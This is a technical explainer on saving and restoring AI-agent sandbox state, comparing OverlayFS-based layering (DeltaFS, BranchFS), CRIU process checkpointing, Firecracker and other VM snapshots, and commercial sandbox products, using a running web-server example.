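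Write-ahead logging relies on the log reaching the disk before the pages it describes. Some sandbox settings give up that guarantee for speed. Brown describes a "volatile" option for OverlayFS that skips all requests to force data to disk, and recommends it only for data that is easy to recreate. The option is reasonable for a short trial that can be restarted, but a poor choice for a long run that has to survive a machine crash.

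### Switching layers while files are open

Containers often use OverlayFS already, so a harness could make checkpoints with almost no copying. After turn ten, it could make the upper directory read-only, use it as another lower layer, and put an empty upper directory on top for turn eleven. To restore the files as they were after turn ten, it would only have to discard the new directory.

Ordinary OverlayFS can't do this in a running sandbox. The harness sets the list of layers when it mounts the filesystem, and Brown warns that changing the underlying directories after that has undefined results. To change the list, the harness would have to unmount the filesystem and mount it again. Linux normally doesn't allow this while the filesystem is in use, as it is in the example, where the shell's current directory is `/workspace/app` and the server has `app.db` open.

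Programs keep using the layers from which they opened their files, even after the new stack is mounted over the old one. The server would therefore write its next row into the directory that was supposed to preserve turn ten. The harness could restart the programs, but they would lose the data they held in memory, and Dong and colleagues found that restarting the agent's process took 0.4 to 17 seconds.

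DeltaFS, the filesystem they built for their DeltaBox sandbox, extends OverlayFS so that it can switch layers while files stay open. In the example, it would work like this:

1. Turn ten ends, and no command is in the middle of a write. DeltaFS freezes the upper directory, which contains the edited `app.py`, the whiteout for `old.py` and the database.
2. It inserts an empty upper directory above the frozen one and raises the filesystem's generation number, say from 10 to 11. It copies no files.
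3. The server still has `app.db` open with generation number 10. The next time the server uses the file, DeltaFS compares the numbers, sees that they differ, and looks the file up in the new stack. If the server is reading, it continues with the frozen version. If it is writing, DeltaFS first copies the file into the new upper directory and connects the server to the copy.
4. The package upgrade on turn eleven also goes into the new directory, so the frozen one stays as it was.
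5. To restore turn ten, DeltaFS goes back to the recorded list of layers and adds another empty upper directory.

Dong and colleagues call step 3 lazy rebinding because DeltaFS updates each open file only when a program next uses it. The switch therefore doesn't have to wait for the kernel to find and update every open file.

DeltaFS takes about as long to restore a checkpoint from 15 turns back as one from the previous turn, because it only has to select a list of layers. Finding a file takes longer as the list grows, but turns that change no files add no layer, and the DeltaBox experiments never stacked more than 15 checkpoints.

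A restore can remove a file that a running program still has open. For example, a server might create a log file on turn eleven and still have it open when the harness restores the files from turn ten. The log file shouldn't exist in the restored directory, but the server may write to it. DeltaFS lets the server keep using a private copy that has no name, so the file doesn't reappear in the directory.

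DeltaFS protects only the directory it manages, which in DeltaBox is the task's repository. Branches in the same virtual machine share the files outside it. If the agent installed a package under `/usr/local/lib`, the package would remain after a rollback and be available to the other branches. Installing it in a virtual environment inside the repository would avoid this.

### Reflinks and write amplification

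Adding a layer takes little work, but after each new layer, OverlayFS copies a whole file again the first time it changes. Adding one row to a 500 MB `app.db` after each checkpoint therefore copies 500 MB each time. Reflinks avoid most of this copying. A reflink is a copy of a single file that uses copy-on-write for each disk block. XFS and Btrfs support reflinks, but ext4 doesn't. When the layers are on an XFS disk with reflinks enabled, OverlayFS uses them for its copies.

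Dong and colleagues measured write amplification, the amount of data written to disk relative to the amount the program changed. They overwrote 4 KiB in files of up to 1 MiB. On ext4, and on XFS without reflinks, the amount written grew in proportion to file size. With reflinks, it stayed the same for all file sizes.

They also replayed real edits by a code-repair agent. For files of 1 to 8 KiB, disk writes per edit fell from 136 KiB to 27 KiB, mostly because XFS writes less bookkeeping data than ext4. For files of 128 to 256 KiB, writes fell from 320.5 KiB to 174 KiB, mostly because of reflinks. That is still a lot for an edit that may change only a few lines, probably because many editing tools rewrite the entire file, which puts even the unchanged text in new blocks.

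Reflinks therefore matter most for large files that programs change in place, such as databases. An agent that edits only small source files would gain little from them.

### BranchFS and the first commit

BranchFS also keeps each branch's changes in a separate layer. It runs as an ordinary program through FUSE, a Linux interface for filesystems that run outside the kernel, so it doesn't need root access or a particular kind of disk. It looks for a file first in the current branch, then in the branch's ancestors, and finally in the base directory. Like OverlayFS, it records each deletion with a marker.

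BranchFS can commit a branch's changes to its parent, an operation that OverlayFS, ZFS and Btrfs lack. Suppose that on turn eleven the developer tries three repairs at once, each in its own branch, while the parent is frozen. The second branch is the first to pass its tests and commit. BranchFS applies that branch's deletions to the parent, copies in the changed files and increments a counter. This invalidates the other two branches, which started from a version of the parent that no longer exists. If a program in one of them is accessing a file through a memory mapping, it receives an error signal that normally ends the program.

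Under this rule, BranchFS never has to merge conflicting changes to a file. The rule works well when the developer needs one working repair and doesn't mind which. But the first branch to finish isn't necessarily the best, and its commit stops the others before they finish. For best-of-N sampling, Wang and Zheng's library runs all the candidates and then commits the one with the highest score. A researcher who wants to compare all three repairs must also collect the results before committing any.

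BranchFS doesn't fully isolate branches. A symbolic link to an absolute path outside the workspace leads to the shared original, so two branches that write through it change the same file. BranchFS can't store named pipes or sockets in a branch. If a file has several hard-linked names, changing it under one name no longer changes it under the others. BranchFS also ignores requests to force data to disk until the branch commits, so a database in an unfinished branch may not survive a machine crash.

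Running outside the kernel also slows reads. Wang and Zheng measured reads at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 on the native filesystem. Letting the kernel read unmodified files directly raised the speed to 7,236. They consider these speeds sufficient because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model.

BranchFS doesn't manage processes, so if a losing branch started a web server, the server can keep running and occupying its port after BranchFS invalidates the branch's files. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call, `branch()`, that would stop such processes and could also branch their memory, but they have not yet implemented it.

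## How does CRIU save and restore running processes?

Saving the disk doesn't save the web server's counter, which exists only in the server's memory. On Linux, the usual tool for saving running programs is CRIU, short for Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace. Developers at the container company Virtuozzo presented it in 2011 as an alternative to building checkpointing into the Linux kernel. Most of CRIU runs outside the kernel as an ordinary program, but its developers had to add some interfaces to the kernel. The container programs Docker and Podman have integrated CRIU. Crab, DeltaBox and DAPLab's Waypoint checkpointing system use CRIU to save process state.

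### Dumping the server

Suppose the harness saves the sandbox's processes after turn ten. They include the agent's shell and the web server, which has process ID 4127. CRIU calls this operation a dump. According to CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore*, it works like this:

1. CRIU starts from one process and finds its threads and child processes in `/proc`, a directory where the kernel presents information about running programs as files. It stops each one with ptrace, the interface that debuggers use to control other programs.
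2. It reads from `/proc` which files each process has open and which areas of memory it uses. It gets the contents of the processor's registers, including the position in the code, partly through ptrace.
3. Some information is available only from inside a process. CRIU therefore makes the server run a system call that reserves a little memory, copies a small program into it and has the server execute that program. CRIU's developers call it parasite code.
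4. The parasite code reports the server's user and privileges and sends its memory through pipes to CRIU, which writes everything to a set of files. CRIU calls these files images, but they are unrelated to container images.
5. CRIU removes the parasite code, puts back the server's original instructions and detaches. By default it then kills the processes. With the option `--leave-running`, they continue.

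CRIU's *Memory dumping and restoring* explains that CRIU skips memory pages that are still identical to a file on disk. The dump includes the counter and also the code from `app.py`, because Python compiled that code into ordinary memory when the server started. It leaves out most of the machine code of Python itself and of the package's compiled libraries, because the kernel maps that code directly from their files. If turn eleven replaced one of those libraries, the harness has to put the old one back before it restores the server.

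CRIU doesn't save the filesystem, so the user has to provide the right one for a restore, according to CRIU's *Incremental dumps*. For this reason, Crab and the agent runtime described in *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both pair CRIU with ZFS snapshots.

The process dump and the filesystem snapshot must also come from the same moment. CRIU's *Advanced usage* strongly discourages `--leave-running`, which lets processes continue after the dump, unless the user understands the consequences. If a process then deletes a file that it had open during the dump, a later restore fails because CRIU can't open that file. Planarian avoids this by freezing all the container's processes until both the CRIU dump and the ZFS snapshot are finished.

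### Restoring the server

To restore the server, CRIU creates new processes and gradually turns them into the old ones:

1. It reads the images and works out which processes share resources, such as an area of memory or an open file. One process will recreate each shared resource, and the others will get it from that process.
2. It creates a process for each one in the dump, with the same process ID as before. The agent can still stop the server with `kill 4127`, which might fail after a replay. In a container, this is the ID that programs inside it see, while the host may use a different one.
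3. Each process opens its files by their paths, creates its sockets and loads its saved memory.
4. The server's process still contains CRIU's own code, which can't remove itself while it is running. It therefore jumps to a small program called the restorer, which sits at addresses that neither CRIU nor the server uses. The restorer removes CRIU's memory and moves the server's memory to its original addresses. The addresses must match because programs store them in their data.
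5. The restorer then restores timers, privileges and threads. An earlier start could make timers fire too soon, and CRIU needs its own privileges until this point.
6. Finally, the restorer calls `sigreturn`, a system call that programs normally use to resume after handling a signal. According to CRIU's *GEMINI.md*, an overview for developers, this loads the state that the process had at the moment of the dump.

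The server continues at the instruction where CRIU stopped it. Its counter is still at 7, and its copy of `DEBUG=1` is still set.

CRIU is good for moving or recovering one run, but less suitable for starting many branches. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimeTravelContainer* that a restore requires elevated privileges, which users of shared computers often lack. Each restored copy also gets its own set of memory pages. If the server uses 2 GB, three branches need about 6 GB, even if they differ only in their counters. Within one process tree, CRIU preserves sharing between a parent and child by loading their common pages before it creates the child. Separate restores have no common parent, so they can't share pages this way.

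### Saving only the pages that changed

CRIU can save only the pages that have changed since the previous dump, which avoids writing the same memory again after every turn. It finds these pages using the soft-dirty bit, which the kernel keeps for each page. *Soft-Dirty PTEs* (Emelyanov, 2013) explains how this bit works.

CRIU writes `4` to the file `/proc/4127/clear_refs`. The kernel then clears the soft-dirty bits of all the server's pages and makes the pages read-only. When the server next writes to one of these pages, the processor interrupts it. The kernel sets that page's bit, makes the page writable again and lets the server continue. Later writes to the same page don't interrupt the server. At the next dump, CRIU reads the bits from another file in `/proc` and saves the pages whose bit is set.

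For example, if the server uses 200 MiB of memory, it has 51,200 pages of 4 KiB. If it changes 300 pages during a turn, the next dump writes about 1.2 MiB of memory. Changing the counter from 7 to 8 adds a whole page to the dump, even though the number takes only a few bytes.

The harness turns on this tracking with the option `--track-mem` and points CRIU to the previous dump with `--prev-images-dir`. The harness can restore any dump in the resulting chain, but each one depends on earlier dumps for the pages it skipped, so the harness can't simply delete the first to save space.

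CRIU can use the same tracking to shorten the pause for programs with a lot of memory. The `pre-dump` command copies most of the memory in advance while the processes keep running. The final dump then saves only the memory that changed in the meantime, plus the other process state. CRIU's *Memory changes tracking* warns that the images from `pre-dump` can't be restored on their own because they contain only part of the information.

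### Why the first dump after a restore is usually a full one

Incremental dumps work best when a run continues without interruption. A tree search restores often, so it can lose most of the benefit of incremental dumps if the first dump after every restore is a full one.

CRIU normally makes a full dump at that point because the restored process has newly created memory, and the kernel marks all new memory as changed. The kernel must do this because a program can release an area of memory and reserve another at the same address. The bits that tracked changes to the old area would be gone, so without this rule CRIU could miss the change.

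The other reason is a safety check in which CRIU compares the time a process started with the time of the previous dump. If the process started later, CRIU saves all its memory, because the process may be unrelated to the one in the dump. Linux reuses process IDs, so a new program might have the original server's ID after that server exits. A program created by copying another can also inherit cleared soft-dirty bits. Without the check, CRIU could combine the new program's few changed pages with the old server's memory. A restored server also fails the check, because restoring it puts the old contents in a new process.

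Planarian resets both records without changing CRIU or the kernel. CRIU can run a script after rebuilding the processes but before they resume. In that script, Planarian writes `4` to each process's `clear_refs` file. The memory still matches the dump it was restored from, so Planarian can safely mark every page as unchanged.

Planarian then changes the recorded dump time to just after the last restored thread started, and waits until that time has passed before letting the processes run. Suppose CRIU dumped the server when the machine had been running for 1,000 seconds, and restored it at 1,600 seconds. Planarian might change the recorded dump time to 1,600.01 seconds. The restored server started before then, so its next dump can be incremental. A program that starts at 1,605 seconds still fails the check and correctly gets a full dump.

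For a rollback, Planarian changes the time in the existing dump. For a fork, it changes the time in a separate copy of the dump for each new sandbox, because two sandboxes might otherwise write to the same files. It also makes a full dump after a fixed number of incremental ones, which limits the length of the chain.

Guo, Chen and colleagues found that, with 8 GB of changed memory, the first snapshot after a rollback was 11 times faster than with CRIU's own incremental method. The advantage should be much smaller for a server with little memory or a search that rarely rolls back. Editing the dump time also removes a protection unless the harness can identify exactly which dump the processes came from. Planarian can, because it does the restore itself.

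### Starting before all the memory has loaded

CRIU can start a restored server before loading all of its memory, since the server may need only a small part to answer its next request. This is called lazy restore, and it uses userfaultfd, a Linux feature that lets one program supply another's missing memory.

During a lazy restore, CRIU sets up the server's memory areas but leaves many of their pages empty, and passes control of those areas to a background program called the lazy-pages daemon. If the page holding the counter is empty when the server tries to read it, the kernel pauses the server and notifies the daemon. The daemon copies the page from the saved images into the server's memory, and the server continues. According to CRIU's *Userfaultfd*, the daemon copies the remaining pages in the background once it has received no such requests for a while.

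The daemon can also fetch pages over the network, which lets a process start on another machine before all its memory has arrived. In both cases, the saved data must stay available until the last page has been copied. A program that soon reads most of its memory gains little, because it keeps stopping to wait for pages.

CRIU supports lazy loading only for private memory that doesn't come from a file. If a parent and child shared pages before the dump, a lazy restore gives them separate copies, which increases memory use. DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues, normally restores by copying a frozen process that it keeps in memory, and falls back to lazy restore if it has discarded that process to free space.

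### What CRIU refuses to dump

CRIU can save a process only if it can also save, or later replace, everything the process is connected to. When it finds something it can't handle, it normally stops with an error. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists many such cases. Some have an option that lets the dump continue:

| What the process is using | What the harness can do |
|---|---|
| A UNIX socket (a connection between programs on one machine) to a process outside the dump | For some sockets, use `--ext-unix-sk` to reconnect at restore |
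| A lock on a file | Use `--file-locks` if all programs that use the lock are in the dump |
| An open file that was deleted under one name but still has another | Use `--link-remap`, which creates a temporary name |
| A debugger such as `gdb` or `strace` | Detach the debugger |
| A file on a filesystem that was unmounted while in use | Close the file |
| A hardware device, such as a GPU | Use a plugin for that device, if there is one |

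Several of these could easily happen in the running example. SQLite locks `app.db` while it writes, so a dump in the middle of a transaction fails without `--file-locks`. If the agent has attached `strace` to the server to debug a hang, the dump fails because CRIU uses the same interface as `strace` and Linux allows only one debugger per process. Open network connections also need their own option. The harness should therefore treat a failed dump as a normal event, and perhaps try again after the next turn.

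Devices are harder to save and restore because part of the program's state may be inside the hardware. CRIU can handle simple virtual devices such as `/dev/null`, but it has no general way to read the state of a real device. The machine used for the restore might not have the same device.

GPU support matters for agents that train or run AI models in the sandbox, since much of their data is in GPU memory. *CRIU* (2024), a study of the tool's use for scientific computing, reports that programs using GPUs did not work with version 3.17.1 in its tests. However, CRIU's release notes for that version mention a plugin for AMD GPUs, so the result may not apply to all hardware. NVIDIA provides a separate tool, `cuda-checkpoint`, that copies GPU memory into the program's ordinary memory, where CRIU can save it.

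Graphical programs have a similar problem because part of their state is in the X server, the program that draws their windows. If the X server is outside the dump, as on an ordinary desktop, CRIU can't save that part.

### What can change without an error

CRIU's developers aim to make anything CRIU can dump restorable, so they say there will never be a list of things that cannot be restored. A restore can still fail if a file has disappeared, and CRIU's manual gives a similar warning about processes that keep running after a dump.

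When a restore fails, the harness can at least detect that something is wrong. The *Checklist* from an earlier attempt to build checkpointing into the kernel says that a refusal with a clear error message is acceptable, but that it is worse for a restore to appear to succeed and the program then to misbehave. Its example is a directory mounted in a second place, which that project's software didn't restore.

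CRIU's *What can change after C/R* lists some differences that a restored program may notice:

- The process has a new start time.
- Counters such as its total processor time may change.
- Sockets, mounts and namespaces (the kernel's separate views for containers) get new internal IDs.
- A small library that the kernel supplies to every program may differ if the restore takes place under another kernel.

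Most programs never read these values. But the agent might have written a monitoring script that identifies the server by its process ID and start time, in case a later process reuses the ID. After the restore, that script would report that the server had restarted. A test that limits the server's processor time might also start counting again from zero. CRIU describes its list as incomplete, and the list doesn't cover changes outside the restored processes, such as the time that has passed since the checkpoint.

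Files can cause either kind of problem. If the server deleted a temporary file before the dump but still had it open, and the file has no other name, CRIU stores its contents in the images. If something deletes an ordinary open file after the dump, the restore fails. If the file's contents have changed, the restored server may use the new contents. For instance, it could read a row that turn eleven added to `app.db`, although its memory dates from turn ten. Changes to files that the server has read and closed are even easier to miss, because CRIU does not need to reopen those files.

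Testing can reveal some of these differences but can't rule them all out. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) use Podman and CRIU to train agents that operate graphical interfaces. They start many short attempts from saved states, partly because delays and animations can make a replay end in a different state. They check the restored environments before using them, but acknowledge that the checks don't prove the entire state is equivalent. An occasional small difference may be acceptable in training, but it is more of a problem when a researcher wants to explain why one branch succeeded and another failed.

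### Why terminals are difficult, and how Waypoint keeps them

The agent's shell reads commands from a terminal and writes its output there. In a sandbox, this terminal is a pseudo-terminal, a pair of connected devices that the kernel creates in software. The shell uses one end, and the program that sends the commands and reads the output uses the other, called the master.

If that program is the harness or a helper outside the sandbox, the master isn't in the dump. CRIU can save the shell's memory, which contains `DEBUG=1`, but the restored shell has no connection to the harness. A new shell would have neither the variable nor the old shell's background jobs.

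CRIU has several ways to replace the missing end. The simplest is `--shell-job`, intended for programs such as `top` that a user started from a shell. With this option, CRIU ignores the missing parts during the dump and attaches the program to an existing terminal during the restore. CRIU's *Inheriting FDs on restore* (2020) shows that the harness can also name the outside terminal when it makes the dump and supply a replacement later. Finally, CRIU can create a new pseudo-terminal and pass its master to the program that requested the restore, which must then connect it to the harness.

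CRIU's *TTYs* says that if both ends of a pseudo-terminal are in the dump, CRIU can save its complete state, including text that one end has sent but the other hasn't read. This is useful for an agent because a restored command might otherwise lose part of its output.

Waypoint includes the shell and its terminal in every checkpoint. According to DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), the system uses OverlayFS for file changes, CRIU for processes, and a persistent session for the shell. Xu's *StateFork-Waypoint* adds that the system has its own software for managing terminals and sessions.

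In the running example, the harness would send all of the agent's commands to one session with `waypoint exec` and save that session with `waypoint snapshot` after turn ten. When the upgrade fails on turn eleven, `waypoint restore` brings back the old package, the server with its counter at 7, and the shell. The next `waypoint exec` reaches that same shell, so `echo $DEBUG` still prints `1` and the current directory is still `/workspace/app`. DAPLab also offers StateFork, which lets a harness use the same commands with Waypoint, Podman or a virtual machine, but what survives a restore depends on which one it uses.

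A harness that uses CRIU directly can get part of the same effect with tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open when a user disconnects. If tmux runs inside the sandbox, it holds the master ends of its terminals, so CRIU can save them together with the shells. The harness should disconnect from tmux before the dump and reconnect after the restore, because an open connection would link a process inside the sandbox to one outside it.

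## What does a virtual machine snapshot capture?

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a snapshot of the whole machine saves the kernel's records of terminals, sockets and locks along with the programs that depend on them. CRIU needs a method for each kind of these objects because its dump doesn't include the kernel.

The kernel inside the virtual machine is the guest kernel, and the computer that runs the virtual machine is the host. The host manages the virtual machine's memory as a set of numbered pages. One page holds the web server's counter. Others hold the shell's `DEBUG=1`, the guest kernel's record that process 4127 has `app.db` open, and any text still waiting in the terminal. The snapshot program copies all the pages without interpreting their contents.

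Several things that made CRIU refuse a dump therefore cause no trouble here. The agent can have `strace` attached to the server, or SQLite can be holding a lock on `app.db`, because everything involved is inside the guest. The main exceptions are network connections to other computers, whose remote ends are outside the guest, and physical GPUs assigned to the guest, whose memory the snapshot program usually can't read.

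The snapshot also includes much that the developer doesn't need, such as background services and files that the guest kernel has cached. The developer has no simple way to restore the server without also restoring the rest of the machine.

### What Firecracker saves

Firecracker is an open-source program from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs small virtual machines, called microVMs. The sandbox company E2B builds on it, as does DeltaBox. According to Firecracker's documentation, a complete snapshot consists of these files:

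- The memory file holds a copy of the guest's memory.
- The state file holds the registers of the virtual processors, including the position in the code, and the state of the virtual devices that Firecracker and the host kernel provide.
- The disk files hold the guest's disks. Firecracker doesn't copy these, so the harness has to.

To save turn ten, the harness has Firecracker pause the machine and write the memory and state files. The harness copies the disk file before resuming the machine, and a reflink makes that copy quick if the host's filesystem supports it. crosvm's *Architecture*, the documentation of a similar program from Google, explains why the pause has to cover both the processors and the devices. The state is in several places, and no operation can read them all at once. If a virtual disk kept working during the copy, it might finish a write that the saved memory still lists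 as pending.

To restore turn ten, the harness starts a new Firecracker process and gives it the memory and state files. The state file contains the path of each disk, but not its contents, so the harness must first put the turn-ten copy of the disk at that path. With three branches, each Firecracker process needs its own copy of the disk at what looks like the same path. The guest's network address is in its memory, so the branches also start with the same address, and the harness has to keep their networks separate.

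Copying memory is simple, but saving the virtual devices requires separate code for each one, and that code can have bugs. Firecracker's release notes for version 1.16.0 list a fix for a serial console that stopped printing if the snapshot was taken while it was sending text. The same release added some processor registers that had been missing from snapshots. These problems are much rarer than the gaps in a Git commit, but they can also go unnoticed until after a restore.

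Taking a snapshot also has small effects on the original machine, according to Firecracker's *fix(doc): Improve accurancy of snapshot documentation*. For example, Firecracker resets vsock, a direct channel between host and guest, which closes any open vsock connections. A harness that sends commands over vsock must reconnect after every checkpoint, even if it never restores one.

### Turn-ten memory on a turn-eleven disk

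Suppose the harness saves the memory and state files after turn ten, but not the disk. When the upgrade fails on turn eleven, the harness restores the saved memory and attaches the disk as it is now.

The guest kernel keeps some filesystem records in memory, including which disk blocks are free. Block 5,000 was free after turn ten, but on turn eleven `pip` stored part of the new library there. The restored kernel still lists the block as free, so it may give it to the server's log file, and the next log entry then overwrites part of the library. The kernel may also write its old copy of a directory over the newer one on disk. The restore may finish without an error, and the damage may appear only when a program loads the library.

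Restoring a virtual machine's memory after its disks have changed is likely to corrupt data, according to Virtuozzo's *Snapshot XML format*, a page about the virtual machine manager libvirt. The same mistake is less harmful with CRIU, because CRIU doesn't roll back the kernel that manages the filesystem. The restored server may read the wrong contents, but the filesystem stays intact.

The opposite combination, saving the disk but no memory, is much safer. The machine boots as it would after a power cut, and the filesystem and database repair themselves as usual. The agent's latest edit to `app.py` may be missing if the guest kernel hadn't yet written it to disk. A snapshot of both disk and memory avoids this loss, because the unwritten edit is still in the guest's memory. Virtuozzo compares restoring such a snapshot to waking a computer from hibernation. Network connections may have timed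 out, but all the files and processes are there.

### Full and incremental snapshots

A full Firecracker snapshot writes all of the guest's memory. An incremental snapshot, which Firecracker calls a diff, writes only the pages that changed since the last snapshot, like an incremental CRIU dump.

Firecracker can't start a machine from a diff alone. The harness must first merge the diff into the full memory file that came before it. If there are several diffs, it must merge them in the order Firecracker made them. It uses the state file from the last diff as is, without merging in the earlier ones.

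When the harness merges the turn-eleven diff into the turn-ten memory file, it overwrites the turn-ten memory. A tree search may still need that older state, so the harness should merge into a copy of the file, preferably a reflink.

Firecracker can find the changed pages by having the host kernel track every page the guest writes to, which takes some processor time. Since version 1.13.0, it can also make a diff without tracking, according to its release notes. In that case, it saves every guest page present in the host's memory, including some that haven't changed. This works only if the host doesn't use swap space, because swapping could move changed pages out of memory.

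Firecracker also avoids CRIU's problem with the first dump after a restore. It marks all pages as unchanged when it loads a snapshot, so the next snapshot can be a diff. The harness has to turn page tracking on again on each load, because Firecracker doesn't save that setting.

Firecracker 1.13.0, released in 2025, made full snapshots generally available but left incremental ones in developer preview. According to its release notes, version 1.15.0, from 2026, fixed a bug that corrupted the memory files of incremental snapshots on x86 machines with more than 3 GiB of memory. Many agent sandboxes have that much memory, so a harness that relied on incremental snapshots from an earlier version may have saved damaged checkpoints.

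### Loading memory on demand

Firecracker resumes a machine without first reading the whole memory file. It maps the file into its own memory, and the host kernel reads each page from the file when the guest first uses it. The mapping is copy-on-write, so the guest's changes never reach the file.

Several branches can therefore run from the same memory file and share the pages that none of them has changed. With CRIU, three restored copies of a 2 GB server needed about 6 GB. Three microVMs that start from one 2 GB memory file and each change 100 MB need at most about 2.3 GB for guest memory.

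The memory file must stay in place and unchanged while any of these machines is running. This conflicts with how Firecracker merges diffs. If the harness merges the turn-eleven diff into the turn-ten file while a branch is still running from it, that branch may read a mixture of old and new pages.

A branch can also lose the benefit of on-demand loading when the harness takes a full snapshot of it, because Firecracker must read every page, including those the branch has never used.

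The harness can instead run a separate program that supplies the pages, as described in Firecracker's *handling page faults on snapshot resume*. That method uses userfaultfd, a Linux feature that CRIU's lazy restore also uses. According to QEMU's *Fast Snapshot Load*, QEMU, a more general virtual machine program, can load snapshots in a similar way, but only on Linux hosts because this feature also depends on userfaultfd.

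### Which product snapshots include live memory?

Commercial sandbox providers usually handle the disk themselves, but they use "snapshot" to mean different things. In E2B, an option determines what a snapshot captures.

By default, E2B saves both the files and the memory when a user pauses a sandbox. When the sandbox in the example resumes, its web server is still running and the counter is still at 7. Resuming continues the same sandbox and doesn't create copies. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* describes a separate operation for branching, which briefly pauses the sandbox, saves its files and memory, and then lets it continue. The developer can then start three new sandboxes from the turn-ten snapshot, each with its own server and a counter at 7.

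Taking a snapshot drops all active connections to the sandbox, including terminal and command streams. The snapshot includes the shell and its terminal because they are inside the guest, but the harness must reconnect to them.

Both operations also have a filesystem-only mode, according to E2B's *filesystem only snapshots*, in which E2B saves no memory and the sandbox reboots when it resumes. As with `docker commit`, this mode keeps the files but loses the running server and `DEBUG=1`.

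A user can get a filesystem-only snapshot without asking for one. E2B can pause a sandbox automatically when its time limit expires. If the host is still busy with an earlier snapshot, E2B retries for about two minutes and then saves only the disk. E2B expects this fallback never to happen under normal conditions and is introducing it region by region. A harness that depends on running processes should still check the pause event, which records the mode E2B used.

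CubeSandbox, another sandbox system that uses virtual machines, also saves both memory and disk. Dong and colleagues tested version 0.3.0 on their tree-search workload and found that creating the memory snapshot took 84% of the checkpoint time. In both CubeSandbox and E2B, the filesystem accounted for at most 11% of the time of any operation. Saving the disk along with memory therefore adds little time, at least on code-repair tasks, where little changes on disk.

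It is less clear what a Daytona snapshot contains. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) describes it as freezing "the live machine", including its running services. Graviet works at Daytona, so the description carries some weight. But the experiment that best shows the value of these snapshots doesn't test whether memory survives. Agents had to repair a service whose progress was stored in a SQLite file outside the Git repository. They succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts from the snapshot and in none from a saved Git diff, but a snapshot of the disk alone would also have restored that file. In the one failed attempt from a snapshot, the new agent started the web server itself, so that attempt doesn't show whether a running server would have survived either.

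A developer can test whether a product's snapshots include live memory by starting a program that counts upwards in memory, taking a snapshot, waiting, and then restoring the snapshot. If the program has the same process ID and continues from the number it had reached when the snapshot was taken, the snapshot included live memory. If the program is missing or has started again from zero, the product restored only files.

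AWS also has a service that runs Firecracker microVMs, and its *Working with snapshots* lists memory, disk and open file descriptors as parts of the snapshot. Firecracker leaves saving the disk to its caller, so the service must add it. AWS takes this snapshot when it finishes building an image, and every new microVM starts from it. A web server could therefore already be running when the agent's first turn starts, but the snapshot can't restore the state at turn ten because it was taken before the agent began.

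| What the harness saved | Files after turn ten | Counter at 7 and `DEBUG=1` | What happens on restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's memory and state files only | No | Yes | Risk of corruption if the disk has changed |
| Firecracker's files plus a copy of the disk | Yes | Yes | The machine continues |
| E2B snapshot or pause, default mode | Yes | Yes | The machine continues |
| E2B snapshot or pause, filesystem-only mode | Yes | No | The machine reboots |
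| CubeSandbox checkpoint | Yes | Yes | The machine continues |
| Daytona snapshot used by Graviet and Shah | Yes | Described as included, but not shown by the SQLite test | A new agent continues from the saved state |
| AWS image snapshot | No, only files from the image build | No | The machine continues from the end of the build |

### Reverting a desktop between tasks

Agents that operate graphical programs depend on more kinds of state than coding agents do. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists browser tabs, cookies, windows, display buffers and clipboard contents, among others. Some of this state is in files, and some is in the memory of several programs that communicate with each other. CRIU can't save a window if the X server that draws it is outside the dump. In a virtual machine, the X server normally runs in the guest along with the applications, so the snapshot includes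 both.

OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in real desktop applications, uses virtual machines partly for this reason. Before each task, it reverts the machine to a prepared starting state and then runs the task's own setup steps, which may download a spreadsheet and open it in an office program. With VMware's desktop software, OSWorld reverts to a named snapshot, which can include a running desktop. On a cloud service, it starts a new machine from a saved disk image, so the desktop has to boot first.

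Reverting a virtual machine to a snapshot deletes files that the previous agent created, undoes its changes to settings and closes programs it left open. It has no effect outside the machine. If the agent shared a document from an online account, the document is still shared when the next task begins. A benchmark has to unshare it through the online service or use a new account for each trial.

Live websites can also make two trials differ, even if the machine starts in the same state. A shop may have changed its prices or moved a button since the last trial. After many visits from the same network address, a site may start requiring visitors to prove they are human. A saved login can fail because the snapshot restores the browser's cookie, but the website may have ended that session since the snapshot was taken.

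Setup steps that run after the revert can also introduce differences. If a download fails or an application opens slowly, the agent may start from a different screen. A harness can compare a screenshot with the expected one before the agent starts, although this won't reveal a difference in an online account.

### Moving a snapshot to another machine

A memory snapshot is much less portable than a container image, which works on most Linux machines with the right type of processor. When they start, programs often check which instructions the processor supports and choose the fastest code for it. A restored program doesn't check again, so it may crash when it uses an instruction that the new host's processor lacks.

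Firecracker's documentation says that snapshots don't work across processor architectures, such as x86 and ARM. They may also fail between two processor models of the same architecture, unless both present the same features to the guest. According to Firecracker's *CPU templates*, a template can hide features that only some machines in a group have. One template lets snapshots move between two generations of Intel server processors, with some loss of speed. The harness has to choose the template before the virtual machine first starts, because programs may already have detected the extra features by the time it takes a snapshot. Firecracker has no template that makes an Intel processor look like an AMD one, or the reverse.

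A template marks a feature as missing but generally doesn't stop programs from using it. A program that uses the feature anyway can run normally on the first host and fail on the second.

A snapshot also depends on the host kernel. The state file contains data from the kernel's virtual machine code, and the meaning of that data can change between kernel versions. Firecracker's developers therefore consider it unstable to save a snapshot under one host kernel and restore it under another, even with the same version of Firecracker.

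New versions of Firecracker can also make old snapshots unusable. Firecracker's *Drop versionize support, substitute with serde* (2024) introduced a new format for the state file, and later versions can't load snapshots from version 1.6.0 or earlier. The snapshot format of crosvm isn't stable either.

Files can also change while being transferred to another machine. Firecracker checks the state file for accidental damage but doesn't check the memory file or the disks, so a corrupted memory file may load without an error. The harness should store a hash of each file when it takes the snapshot and check the files against those hashes before the restore.

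These limits matter little for a tree search that finishes within a day on identical machines, but they matter more to a researcher who wants to branch from turn ten again a year later. The saved disk will probably still boot on a newer host with the same architecture, but the memory file may need the original processor model, host kernel and Firecracker version. The researcher should record all three with the snapshot and keep the commands that start the server, in case only the disk is still usable.

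## How can a running sandbox be copied without writing its memory to disk?

A live fork lets a new branch share the running sandbox's memory pages by copy-on-write, so the memory doesn't have to be written to a file first, as it does with a Firecracker snapshot or a CRIU dump. Unix has long done this for single processes with the system call `fork()`. In 2026 three research groups extended the idea to agent sandboxes, and each had to work around what `fork()` leaves out.

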